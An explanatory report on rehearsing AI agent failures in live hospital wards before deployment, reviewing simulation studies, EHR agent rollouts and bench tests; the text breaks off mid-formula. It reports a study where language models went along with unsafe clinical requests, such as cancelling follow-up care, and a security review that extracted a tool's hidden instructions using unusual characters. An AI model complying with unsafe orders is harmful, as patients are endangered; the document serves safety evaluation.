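# Rehearsing AI Agent Failures in Real Clinical Workflows Before Deployment

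## What is rehearsed, and why a hospital would do it

In situ simulation is a staged clinical event that a hospital runs in a real care area, with the staff who work there and their usual equipment and systems. For example, a ward team might answer an emergency call in which a manikin or an actor takes the patient's place. The staff fetch the resuscitation trolley, telephone the blood bank, open the record and draw up the drugs, as they would on any other shift. Observers take notes, and afterwards the participants hold a debriefing, a structured discussion of what happened and why.

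Hospitals run these exercises partly for training and partly to inspect the hospital itself, because a team working at full speed runs into problems that nobody sees on a quiet walk round the ward. Such a problem is usually called a latent safety threat, meaning a flaw in a care system that stays unnoticed until circumstances make it dangerous to patients. Examples include an oxygen connector that does not fit the new beds and a call button that rings at a desk where nobody sits at night. Hospitals also run these exercises in new wards and trauma bays before they open, while moving a monitor or redrawing a floor plan is still cheap.

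Hospitals could use the same method to test software that takes actions in patients' care. A live rehearsal is an in situ simulation that includes an AI agent, with the organisers staging or provoking the agent's failures. It uses an invented patient on a real ward with its usual staff, and takes place before go-live, the point when the agent's actions begin to affect real patients.

### A flaw between parts that each work

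Hospitals can already check an AI system more cheaply with a bench test, which takes place away from the ward and uses stored cases, prepared questions or a software copy of the record system. The Pittsburgh health system UPMC has built a platform for this called Ahavi. According to UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), Ahavi runs AI tools on de-identified patient data so that the hospital can see their effects without disrupting care. A bench test can show whether a tool gives good answers, but it is less effective at finding faults that arise only when the tool, people and other software interact.

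Suppose an agent reads a patient's medication list at 9 a.m. and drafts the take-home prescriptions. At 10:30 a blood result shows that the patient's kidney function has fallen, and the ward doctor halves the dose of one drug. At noon a second doctor, who is covering discharges, opens the agent's draft and approves it. The agent copied the list correctly, the laboratory filed its result on time, the chart holds the new dose, and the approval screen displays what the agent drafted. The patient still goes home on the old dose because the screen doesn't show that the list changed after the agent read it.

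Each part would pass its own test. Engineers with a full copy of the record system could reproduce the sequence in a bench test, but only if someone had first thought of it, and the people most likely to think of it are those who cover discharges at noon. Even then, the test wouldn't show whether the second doctor, busy with other patients, would have noticed the mismatch anyway.

### From AI that advises to AI that acts

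Until recently, most clinical AI produced a single output for a person to read, such as a risk score or a marked-up scan. Nothing happened to the patient until someone acted on it. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by using other software, for example to place an order or send a message.

Researchers define AI agents slightly differently. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it does at least one of four things: works in several steps, with earlier results shaping later ones; uses outside tools or databases; keeps track of the task as it goes; or divides the work among several cooperating modules. This definition depends on how the system is built, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. Asking a general chatbot a medical question does not qualify. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues,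 2026) uses a similar definition and adds that these abilities do not imply unrestricted clinical autonomy but do create new requirements, including limits on what the system may do and ways to recover from its errors.

For a hospital, an AI agent's most consequential feature is its ability to use other software. A sceptical reader may catch a wrong sentence in a summary, but a wrong booking looks like every other booking in the clinic's calendar, and the clinic's own systems will send reminders for it. In much current practice, the agent prepares an order or a message and a clinician approves it. The clinician then has to find any faults in a finished order instead of working it out from the beginning.

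### What hospitals run in late 2026

The centre of this market is the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital software that holds patient records and carries orders, results and messages. Epic, the largest EHR company, has 43.7% of the acute-care market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). It sells three AI assistants. Penny handles billing work, Art helps clinicians with their notes, and Emmie, according to MedCity News (2026), helps patients with scheduling, preparing for visits and understanding laboratory results. Epic also offers Agent Factory, which lets hospitals build their own agents without writing code. Early adopters were using Agent Factory in August 2026, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027. In October, Epic extended all these tools so that they can carry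 out tasks in other companies' applications as well as its own, according to Landi's *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (2026).

Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) describes Advocate Health as already using autonomous agents for inpatient pharmacy and for preparing the charts of infusion patients. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) reports that the pharmacy agent reads a patient's history, medicines and progress notes and writes a short summary for the pharmacist who verifies the medication order. Other agents at Advocate automate parts of infusion scheduling and of the messages that prepare patients for treatment. Although the pharmacy agent is called autonomous, it advises, while the scheduling and messaging agents come closer to acting.

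ECU Health, a nine-hospital system in North Carolina, uses one agent to summarise records for nurses who arrange transfers and another to prepare case managers for daily discharge rounds. ECU Health reports saving about 20 hours of chart review a week and says the transfer agent has produced no hallucinations (invented statements) since deployment. HLTH does not explain how anyone checked for hallucinations, so the count of zero is weak evidence that there were none.

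Drafting is also more common than independent action in the other areas. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, Art drafts the note that explains a test result to the patient, and the clinician reviews and edits it in the inbox. Art also drafts discharge summaries, which describe the hospital stay. Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26: Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026) reports Epic's claim that clinicians at several organisations finish these summaries 20% to 30% faster with the drafts, a figure that does not measure accuracy.

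Other developers are planning or building similar tools. Oracle, which also sells an EHR, says it plans to offer agents for tracking referrals and follow-up care. Pennic's *How HonorHealth Embeds Qventus AI Teammates to Automate EHR Workflows* (2026) reports that the health system HonorHealth has joined the company Qventus to develop autonomous "AI teammates" that work inside the EHR. In November, Scale AI's *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026) announced five applications for hospital tasks such as sorting referrals and investigating safety events.

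Epic reports that more than 300 health systems use AI summaries. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026), written for the consultancy BRG, reports that only 3% of health systems have deployed agentic AI. These figures can both be true because most summaries are advice, which doesn't count as agentic AI. The 3% figure also suggests that most hospitals have not yet had their first go-live, which is when a rehearsal would be most useful.

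The clearest step towards action has come outside hospitals, in Utah, where the company Doctronic runs an AI agent that renews existing prescriptions. It operates under a special agreement with the state that covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Human review loosens in stages. Physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy and, according to Healthesystems, check those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.

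In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first stage. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In a spring update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements reported by then as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

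Utah is widening the programme anyway. In October it signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports that three newly approved pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

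### How much testing comes first

In a survey that UPMC published with KLAS Research, 92% of respondents said their organisations evaluate outside AI tools before deployment, but only 44% had a dedicated platform or environment for doing so. Some followed formal protocols, while others relied on small pilots or informal methods. Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers* gives the sample as only 27 healthcare leaders, so the 44% amounts to about a dozen people. UPMC also has its own testing platform to promote. The questions covered AI tools of every kind, most commonly those for clinical documentation, so we can learn little from the answers about how a hospital tests an agent that books appointments or places orders.

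Some of the testing evidently happens after launch. As soon as case managers at ECU Health used the agent in their rounds, they complained that its discharge summaries were too long, and the team adjusted its instructions. HLTH reasonably presents this as a lesson in listening to clinicians. A morning's rehearsal with a few case managers might well have exposed the problem earlier. An overlong summary does little harm, but the next fault of this kind could be more serious.

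Doctronic's staged review is much more careful, but it still differs from a rehearsal in that the 250 patients are real. Physicians check the agent's work before it reaches the pharmacy, so they should catch most errors. Deliberately provoking a failure to see whether the physician catches it would be unsafe in the first stage, but a hospital can do this safely with an invented patient.

The research literature does not fill the gap. Fan and colleagues mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulated settings (mostly computer environments with no ward or staff), past patient data and small expert panels. Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 223 studies. The evidence for rehearsal comes mostly from medical teams practising emergencies, with some from studies of clinicians using AI that only advises. Applying it to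 agents that act is a plausible inference, since the staff, the handovers and the time pressure are the same, but a hospital that adopts the method now would be among the first to find out how well it works for agents.

### An invented ward

In an invented example, an AI agent helps discharge patients from a 28-bed medical ward, where about 8 patients go home each day. For each discharge, the agent reads the record and reconciles the medicines, comparing what the patient took before admission with what the ward has been giving to work out what the patient should take at home. It drafts about 10 orders, such as prescriptions, blood tests and referrals. It also books the follow-up appointment and sends the patient a message with instructions. A clinician approves the orders, but the bookings and messages go out without that check.

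Eight discharges a day with 10 orders each produce about 80 drafts. A clinician who spends 30 seconds on each needs 40 minutes to approve them all, or a little over 13 minutes at 10 seconds each. If one draft in a hundred were wrong, the clinician would see fewer than one wrong order a day on average. Someone who has approved several hundred correct drafts in a row has a strong incentive to speed up.

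An error can remain in the unchecked steps even after a clinician corrects it elsewhere. Suppose the clinician spots a wrong dose and corrects it, but the agent has already sent the patient's message. The message and the medicine box now show different doses. The ward nurse who goes through the medicines before the patient leaves might notice if the nurse sees the message, and so might the pharmacist or a daughter who rings the ward that evening. In a live rehearsal, the organisers could set up this mismatch for an invented patient at the hour when most discharges happen, and watch who notices it and how long it takes.

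## What in situ simulation has found, and how strong the evidence is

Studies of in situ simulation, mostly about cardiac arrests, trauma calls and difficult births, leave little doubt that it helps staff find real and sometimes dangerous flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws staff miss, and the evidence that patients do better afterwards is weak.

### Flaws in working departments

*Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* (Bentley, Meshel and colleagues, 2022), one of the fullest accounts, describes 74 staged cardiac arrests over two years at a public hospital in New York City. Staff learned from monthly emails that simulations would take place, but not when or where, so those who responded presumed each call was real. They had to find the location, fetch the defibrillator and the crash cart (the trolley of resuscitation equipment) and work out who was in charge. Most scenarios lasted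 5 to 15 minutes, followed by a debriefing of 10 to 30 minutes.

From their notes and video recordings, the organisers identified 106 different latent safety threats after merging repeated problems, or 1.43 per simulation. Of these, 41 concerned resources and organisation, 36 technical skill, 21 equipment and 8 medication. Four needed fixing immediately: wires lay on the floor, a crash cart had no defibrillator pads, a mask for ventilating the patient was missing from its usual place, and an airway cart had no breathing tubes even though its signed stocking list included them. The simulations also showed that bedside buttons labelled "Code Blue", the usual American term for a cardiac arrest, alerted the nursing station instead of the arrest team.

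In one simulation, a doctor asked for the drill used to put a line into a patient's bone when no vein is available. A nurse brought the kit, but it held only children's needles and the patient was an adult. The simulation team had the kit restocked. Later that day, a real patient on the same unit went into cardiac arrest, and the staff used the new needles. Few accounts connect a rehearsal so directly to a specific patient, but one case can't show how often rehearsals affect real patients' care.

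Close study of video can reveal far more threats. At a major trauma centre, researchers filmed 12 unannounced simulations, one a month, with the on-call trauma team. Experts in human factors, the study of how people work with their equipment and surroundings, then transcribed and coded the recordings. *Trauma Resuscitation Using in situ Simulation Team Training (TRUST) study* (2021) reports 843 threat events of 38 kinds. The researchers considered 23 of those kinds critical. Bentley and colleagues cite the study as finding over 150 critical threats, but that figure appears to be the 152 critical events in a single theme, the physical workspace. Other themes included unclear accountability and demands beyond one person's capacity, which are also plausible problems for a clinician approving 80 of an agent's drafts a day.

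Equipment is the most common type of threat in many studies. *Using in Situ Simulation to Identify Latent Safety Threats in Emergency Medicine* (2024), a systematic review of 15 studies in working emergency departments, ranks equipment first at 83%, followed by teamwork and communication at 67%. (83% of 15 is not a whole number, so the percentages presumably leave out some of the studies.) In *Detecting latent safety threats in an interprofessional training*, Couto, Barreto and colleagues (2018) found 56 threats in 49 scenarios at an emergency department in São Paulo, and 41% of the threats concerned equipment. The department had recently introduced a new children's ventilator and new defibrillator pads, which the researchers think might explain the high share. If they are right, simulation is good at detecting the problems that new devices cause in their first months, and an AI agent would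 be similarly new.

New Zealand's national NetworkZ programme brings hospitals half-day courses that each include three in situ simulations. Long, Webster and Holliday (2022), in *Latent safety threats and countermeasures in the operating theater*, studied sessions at 21 hospitals and found that the common threats concerned knowledge and skills, teamwork, tasks and technology, and the working environment. Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, collected 885 threats from the reports of 67 NetworkZ courses. In the subset they followed up, teamwork problems outnumbered equipment problems by 77 to 46. NetworkZ teaches teamwork, so its participants and instructors may be more likely to notice and record teamwork problems.

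### New buildings, and the nearest precedents for software

Staff can test a new hospital before it has any patients, just as they can test a new agent. After Hurricane Sandy destroyed the emergency department at New York University's Langone Medical Center, staff ran 15 simulations in the rebuilt department before it opened, according to Medwid, Smith and Gang (2015), in *Use of in-situ simulation to investigate latent safety threats*.

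*Commissioning simulations to test new healthcare facilities* (Kaba and Barnes, 2019) describes a much larger effort at a 300-bed hospital in Calgary that opened in phases from 2012. About 2,000 staff took part in its simulations, counting some people more than once. They practised emergencies and ordinary "day in the life" activities. In one exercise, the diagnostic imaging department called an ambulance, and the crew couldn't find the way in. They had assumed they should drive to the emergency department's ambulance bays, which were not yet in use. The hospital then arranged tours for the ambulance crews.

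A fire drill combined with a power cut showed that a woman who needed an urgent caesarean during a fire alarm would have had no lift to the operating theatres. The labour ward was on the seventh floor and the theatres were on the third, with a dedicated lift for women who needed a caesarean. When the alarm went off, the building's control system sent the lifts to the main level, as designed. The hospital bought evacuation sleds for the stairs and put a set of caesarean instruments on the seventh floor in case the patient could not be moved.

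Of these cases, this is the closest to what a hospital might fear from an agent. An automatic system correctly followed its own rules and thereby blocked an urgent task that depended on it. Testing the lift alone would have confirmed that it went where it should. One drill was enough to establish how the lift responds to an alarm because that response is fixed, but an agent built on a language model may act differently when the same situation recurs.

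Precedents that involve clinical software are harder to draw on. Hospitals rehearse before they switch on a new EHR, and they practise working on paper for when it fails. These exercises are natural models for testing an agent, but the main studies of latent threats are about teams, rooms and equipment, and give no detection rates for such exercises. The nearest precedent for warning systems is a 2013 project that used in situ simulation to assess and improve an emergency department's detection of life-threatening heart rhythms by remote monitoring. *Design of simulation-based medical education* (Sørensen, Østergaard and colleagues, 2017), a review of simulation settings, cites the project. The other technology in these studies is simpler, such as the nurse-call, paging and telephone systems in which the Calgary simulations found gaps.

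### Why the counts differ so much

The number of threats per simulation varies more than 300-fold between programmes. The table includes one further collection, *Learning from latent safety threats identified during simulation to improve patient safety*, and the programme at the Royal Brompton Hospital in London, which Knight, MacGloin and colleagues reviewed in *Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program* (2018).

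| Source | Sessions | What the researchers counted | Total | Per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST study | 12 simulations | Every threat event coded from video | 843 | 70 |
| TRUST study | 12 simulations | Kinds of threat | 38 | 3.2 |
| *Learning from latent safety threats* | 232 simulations | Classified threats | 1,318 | 5.7 |
| Weller and colleagues | 67 courses, about 201 simulations | Threats in local organisers' reports | 885 | 4.4 per simulation |
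| Bentley and colleagues | 74 simulations | Different threats after merging repeats | 106 | 1.4 |
| Couto and colleagues | 49 simulations | Threats on a debriefing checklist | 56 | 1.1 |
| Knight and colleagues | 201 courses | Threats recorded at debriefing | 44 | 0.2 |

The two rows for the trauma study show how much the number of threats depends on the counting rule. The same 12 simulations yield 70 threats each if a problem counts every time it occurs, and about 3 each if it counts once for the whole study. Bentley and colleagues merged repeats, but they also report how often some problems occurred: trouble with the defibrillator (29 times), failure to assign roles (27), lack of an identified leader (15), trouble with the step stool (14), overcrowding (12), poor knowledge of chest compressions (10) and trouble with the backboard (9). These seven problems occurred 116 times, more than the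 programme's total of 106 different threats.

The number of threats found also depends on how much effort goes into looking. In the emergency medicine review, an approach that combined observers and participants from several professions had the highest yield, at 43 threats per case. In São Paulo, facilitators had ten minutes for debriefing before the emergency bay had to be ready for patients again, and Couto and colleagues acknowledge that this may have limited the discussion. A programme's age may also affect the count. At the Royal Brompton, the number of threats peaked in 2012 and then fell each year. Staff may have been fixing the problems, but they may also have grown used to the remaining flaws, or the scenarios may have become familiar.

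Researchers disagree on what counts as a threat. An empty slot in a crash cart is clearly a flaw in the system. The São Paulo list also includes a pulse that nobody checked and a drug that nobody gave, which are lapses by staff on the day. The same events would produce a shorter list if the researchers counted only the conditions that made these lapses likely.

Scores for seriousness have similar problems. Bentley and colleagues multiplied a frequency score by a severity score, each from 1 to 4, and treated any result above 8 as high risk. Fifteen threats met that threshold. A threat had to score at least 3 on both scales to qualify, so a flaw with the highest severity score but a frequency score of 2 would not count as high risk. The frequency score drew partly on local doctors' experience of real emergencies, and no one has that kind of experience with a newly installed agent. A hospital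 that used this scale for agent failures could easily give a low priority to a rare but lethal one.

For these reasons, a hospital can't use 1.43, or any other figure in the table, as the number of flaws a rehearsal should find. The figures are more useful for comparing a programme's results over time, if its methods stay the same.

### Whether it has to be the real ward

Advocates of in situ simulation argue that it exposes flaws that testing elsewhere would miss. For some flaws this is true almost by definition, since a simulation centre with its own well-stocked crash cart could not have revealed that a particular cart in clinical use had no defibrillator pads. However, inspecting that cart would also have revealed the problem. Bentley and colleagues did not compare their simulations with a thorough physical inspection, so their study can't show how many of the 21 equipment threats could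 be found only by simulation. The case is stronger for problems that depend on people under pressure. One labour ward team performed well but couldn't quickly find a scalpel for an emergency caesarean, because scalpels had no standard place outside the operating theatre and nobody there had ever needed to find one in a hurry.

Sørensen and colleagues found only a handful of direct comparisons between settings, and concluded that the choice of setting does not seem to affect what individuals and teams learn. But in situ simulation did give hospitals more information about their own organisation, especially about technology and tools.

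The best evidence on in situ simulation is a randomised trial that Sørensen led in Copenhagen. The researchers assigned 100 maternity and anaesthesia staff to teams of ten, which practised an emergency caesarean and a severe haemorrhage. Half the teams worked in the real delivery room and operating theatre. The others used a doctors' on-call room and the corner of a lecture hall, furnished with the usual equipment. Scores on a knowledge test rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups, and experts who rated videos of the teams saw no difference between the two groups. The teams in the real rooms found the exercise more authentic and suggested more changes to the organisation.

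That last result modestly supports the case for live rehearsal. Each setting had five teams. The extra suggestions came from participants, and the trial did not establish how many pointed to real hazards. The two groups gave similar answers when asked in a questionnaire whether the simulations had inspired changes to procedures or guidelines. The off-site rooms were also inside the same hospital, so the trial did not compare a ward with a distant simulation centre. Another randomised trial in the review used a simulation centre, but compared it with training rooms in hospitals and measured knowledge, basic tasks and teamwork.

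*Simulation to assess the safety of new healthcare teams and new facilities*, a 2011 study, also does not settle where people find more threats, because its laboratory sessions had a separate purpose. The study prepared staff for a new satellite hospital with a children's emergency department, which would run without the trainee doctors and specialists of the main site. The researchers used laboratory simulations to define staff roles and the scope of each person's practice. A laboratory suits that task because the team can try different divisions of labour before the building is ready.

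A hospital could reasonably rehearse an agent in both settings. Staff can use any quiet room to learn how to approve or reject its drafts. The ward is better for finding problems such as a discharge desk with only one working printer or two doctors sharing a login, provided that someone wants to know about them and has the authority to fix them.

### Whether the threats match real incidents

Knight and colleagues tested whether the threats found in simulations at the Royal Brompton's paediatric intensive care unit resembled incidents in real care. They compared the 44 threats from 201 courses between 2008 and 2015 with 1,946 incidents that staff had reported over the same period and the year before it. Only 24 incidents, about 1%, resembled a threat from the simulations, and 34 of the 44 threats never appeared in the incident reports.

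Knight and colleagues conclude that simulation can identify important threats that reporting systems miss. This is plausible, especially for rare events, and staff do not report everything that goes wrong. But the numbers would be the same if many of the 34 threats were unlikely ever to affect a patient, or if the unit fixed them before they did. The study had no comparison unit to separate these explanations. The matches are also less independent than they look, because the organisers based their scenarios on real events, including serious incidents. Several of the matching incidents had happened before the simulation.

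One sequence of events is more persuasive, because the simulation exposed a kind of failure that later occurred in real care. The team staged a catastrophic haemorrhage involving the intensive care unit and the blood laboratory, and someone collected the wrong unit of blood. Before the team repeated the exercise in 2012, a real child received blood intended for another patient after an identification error. The hospital changed its rules so that laboratory staff could hand blood directly to intensive care staff, and in 2013 the intensive care unit dealt with four major haemorrhages without a reported incident. Problems returned in 2014 and 2015, when staff did not activate the emergency call properly and had trouble reaching the blood technician.

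Other fixes had similarly mixed results. After the unit began testing its emergency buzzers regularly, staff reported no more buzzer failures. But the unit ran short of one type of carbon dioxide monitoring line three more times after changing its ordering system to prevent shortages.

The mismatch in subject is more troubling for anyone planning to test an agent. Medication accounted for 512 of the 806 incidents that the researchers could categorise (64%), but only 3 of the 44 threats found in simulation. Many of the medication incidents involved record-keeping errors and spilled controlled drugs, which a resuscitation scenario is unlikely to produce. An agent that drafts prescriptions would therefore work in an area where the unit reported most of its incidents but its simulations found few threats. The organisers of a live rehearsal would need to write scenarios about routine prescribing,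 because emergency scenarios might not reveal those problems.

### Whether patients fare better

Hospitals would most like to know whether rehearsals prevent deaths and injuries, but such effects are difficult to measure. Bentley and colleagues cite an estimate of 292,000 cardiac arrests a year in American hospitals, with 25.8% of patients surviving. That is about 50 arrests a year at each of roughly 6,000 hospitals. If training raised survival to 30%, a considerable improvement, a conventional trial would need about 1,800 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An average hospital would take more than 35 years to see enough arrests for one group.

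Researchers have therefore mostly measured more immediate effects of the training. *The Role of High-Fidelity Team-Based Simulation in Acute Care Settings*, a 2018 systematic review, included only four studies that evaluated effects on patient outcomes. In one study it covered, the behaviours that observers scored returned to their old level once the simulations stopped. *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes*, a 2026 review of critical care for children and newborns, describes a programme after which teams were significantly faster at starting a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Speed probably helps those patients, but it is a measure of the process rather than of patient outcomes. For emergency teams that treat children, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*,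 judge the evidence of a direct effect on outcomes such as survival to be suggestive and of limited certainty.

NetworkZ, in New Zealand, came closest to a large trial. The training reached health districts in four groups, one group a year, which let researchers compare districts that had begun training with those still waiting. Assignment to groups was partly random. Nineteen of the 20 districts took part, and 41% of about 3,800 eligible staff attended. The main measure for patients was the number of days they spent alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after surgery.

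Across 436,785 surgical cases, that number rose by 0.12 days, or just under three hours, per patient. The researchers could not separate the effect of training from other changes over the same years, including the COVID-19 pandemic. Staff rated their own teamwork 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale after the programme, but observers who watched teams go through the surgical safety checklist saw no important change.

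In an earlier, smaller study at two New Zealand hospitals, observers scored teamwork in 224 operations before training and 213 afterwards, and the scores improved by more than 20%. Previous research had linked better scores to fewer complications, so the researchers expected patients to benefit. The national results do not confirm this, but they do not rule it out, because most eligible staff never attended and New Zealand's surgical results may already have been good. Three months after a course, hospitals had also resolved only 28% of the flaws that Weller and colleagues followed up.

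The trial also had a different purpose from an agent rehearsal. NetworkZ was meant to improve teamwork, and its designers hoped the benefit would show up across all surgery. A hospital would rehearse an agent mainly to find and correct particular faults before go-live, and it could do that without measurably changing the average patient's recovery. Even so, the New Zealand results are a good reason not to promise that rehearsals will improve outcomes.

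### Where the method may be blind

None of these studies could measure what share of a department's flaws it found, because nobody knew how many there were. The NetworkZ organisers do not try to provoke errors or mislead participants, so their scenarios contain no set of known faults for measuring detection. An agent rehearsal could improve on this by planting faults. If the organisers plant ten wrong orders and the staff stop seven, the catch rate for those orders is 70%, although the number of other faults still in the system would remain unknown.

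Where and when simulations are held also introduces bias. The New York programme was nominally hospital-wide, but 58 of its 74 simulations took place in emergency departments or on the labour ward, and none on an ordinary adult medical or surgical ward. Organisers also avoid busy periods because real patients come first. In São Paulo, they scheduled scenarios for times when they expected few patients, and still cancelled 9 of 58. Sørensen and colleagues report cancellation rates of 28% to 67% for unannounced simulations. The exercises that go ahead will therefore tend to fall on calmer shifts, when staff have more time to notice a mistake. Rehearsing the discharge agent at a quiet hour could overstate how reliable the approving doctor would be at a busy one.

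The scenarios are also short and crowded. In a simulated cardiac arrest, everyone knows that something is wrong, the team stands around one bed, and most of what matters happens within 15 minutes. In the earlier example of the outdated discharge prescription, the error develops over several hours, and nobody who handles the prescription has reason to suspect a problem. The "day in the life" exercises in Calgary are a better model for this kind of error than most of the resuscitation studies, but Kaba and Barnes do not report detection rates for them.

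Finally, much of the research is vague about how it reached its findings. *The use of healthcare simulation to identify and address latent safety threats* (2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, examined 66 studies whose main aim was to find such threats. A third did not state how they identified the threats, and about 42% did not clearly explain how they analysed them. The reviewers also checked whether the studies used systems theory, which explains outcomes by how people, tools, tasks and surroundings affect one another. Only 13 studies used it throughout, while 29 used it in part and 24 showed little or no sign of it.

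The reviewers argue that without such a framework, investigators are more likely to blame individuals for not following the rules, and then to choose remedies aimed at individual behaviour. In the discharge case, an observer could easily write down that the second doctor failed to check the kidney result, and the hospital might then send all doctors a reminder and leave the approval screen as it was.

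## Choosing between bench tests, silent trials and live rehearsal

A hospital can test an agent in five ways: a bench test, a silent trial, a session in a simulation centre, a live rehearsal and supervised live use, in which the agent works on real patients while staff check what it does. It makes sense to use them roughly in this order, from lowest cost and risk to highest.

### Bench tests

A bench test runs the real AI, sometimes on real patient records with the names removed, but without the staff, the ward or real consequences. It suits questions about the AI's own behaviour and can be repeated thousands of times, which would be impossible on a ward.

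*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, a study led from Mount Sinai in New York, tested whether 20 language models would go along with unsafe requests, using about 10.1 million repetitions. Each model read a short clinical case containing an unsafe request and chose among four actions, two harmful and two safe. In one case, the previous day's discharge plan called for blood tests and a visit to the family doctor within a week, and someone asked the model to arrange neither, to save work. The researchers varied the pressure, for example by adding an order from a senior doctor or a promise to take the blame. In some runs they also added a short reminder to verify or escalate anything unsafe.

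The models chose a harmful action in 16.6% of answers without the reminder and 10.1% with it. These figures combine 501 cases written from invented templates with 100 taken from real discharge plans. The reminder cut harmful choices from 10.6% to 7.2% in the invented cases and from 46.6% to 24.5% in the discharge cases. A hospital planning a discharge agent should care more about the discharge cases, where the models still went along with about one unsafe request in four after the reminder.

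Pressure made only a small difference in the invented cases. According to the counts in Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, the study's supplement, models without a reminder chose a harmful action 9.6% of the time when the wording was neutral and 11.5% of the time when a senior doctor gave the order. A test without pressure would therefore have found most of the harmful choices.

The models were also inconsistent. In *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026), 80.4% of the groups of ten repeated runs gave the same category of answer throughout. Some of the other groups switched between safe and harmful choices, so one safe answer is weak evidence that a model will choose safely again. The format also made the task easier, because the list of options always included a safe action, such as escalating to a colleague. An agent at work would have to come up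 with that itself. Nordqvist describes the study as a proof of concept and does not offer its rates as estimates of risk in hospitals.

Other bench tests ask the AI to act, but they differ in whether its actions take effect. MedAgentBench gives an agent 300 tasks and the records of about 100 patients. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) explains that the benchmark never passes the agent's orders to its record server. It only checks that the order is in a readable format and returns a success message, so an agent that looked for its order afterwards would not find it. *PhysicianBench* (2026) carries out the agent's actions in a working record system and checks that the record changed correctly, across 100 long tasks from real consultations. In the test environment of *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), each action changes what the agent sees next, and an action moves the case forward only if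 the agent has met that action's prerequisites. The last two are better models for a hospital whose agent will place orders or make bookings.

Long tasks are hard for agents to complete reliably. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), which covers insurance approvals and care management, the best agent completed 28.0% of tasks on a single attempt. When agents attempted each task three times, none completed more than 20% of tasks every time. Developers have released stronger models since that test in May, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Scores also depend on which AI model does the marking, and this finding will stay useful for longer. The best agent's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8% when a different model marked its work.

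A good average can also hide what matters to a patient. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark that gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. It also cites research on multi-agent medical systems, in which agents that rarely invented statements on their own did so at rates approaching 14% when they worked in a chain, because later agents built on earlier ones' errors. A hospital can catch these compounded errors in bench tests, but only if it tests the whole chain.

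Bench tests are also the right place to look for security flaws, which clinicians at a rehearsal would probably never notice. Duke University's health system spent four months on a security review of Scout, its AI tool for searching patient records. According to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), one version relied on the EHR to limit whose records a user could open instead of enforcing the limit itself. Reviewers could also substitute unusual characters to extract more of Scout's hidden instructions than its developers intended. Duke resolved the findings before offering Scout more widely.

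Most published tests of agents measure the agent and leave out the people around it. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from all sectors, published between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these, 83% included technical measures, such as task success and speed. Only 30% included human-centred measures, such as trust and fit with the workflow, and only 5% followed behaviour over time. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the paper's separate figures for academic and industry work (96% and 87%) are both higher than the overall 83%. But the imbalance is large, and a hospital that asks a vendor for evidence will probably receive technical results and have to produce the rest itself.

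### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital connects the AI to its working systems and runs it on current patients' data in real time, but staff do not see or react to the outputs, and the outputs change nothing. The trial cannot affect patients' care, but using their data still raises questions of consent and privacy.

A silent trial can expose faults unrelated to accuracy. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running such trials on AI that reads pathology slides. The system may fail to identify an eligible patient, a slide may be unavailable, the job may crash, or the result may arrive too late to be useful. Tests on stored cases that have already been collected and cleaned will rarely reveal these problems.

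*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images to estimate whether a baby with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. Most such swelling goes away without surgery, but families may face years of scans and sometimes invasive tests before they know.

The researchers measured the model mainly by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how many true cases a model catches, and how many false alarms it raises, as one moves the cut-off score for an alarm. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick at random one kidney that needed surgery and one that did not. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives the first kidney the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

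AUROC = P(higher score for the kidney that needed surgery) + ½ × P(equal scores)

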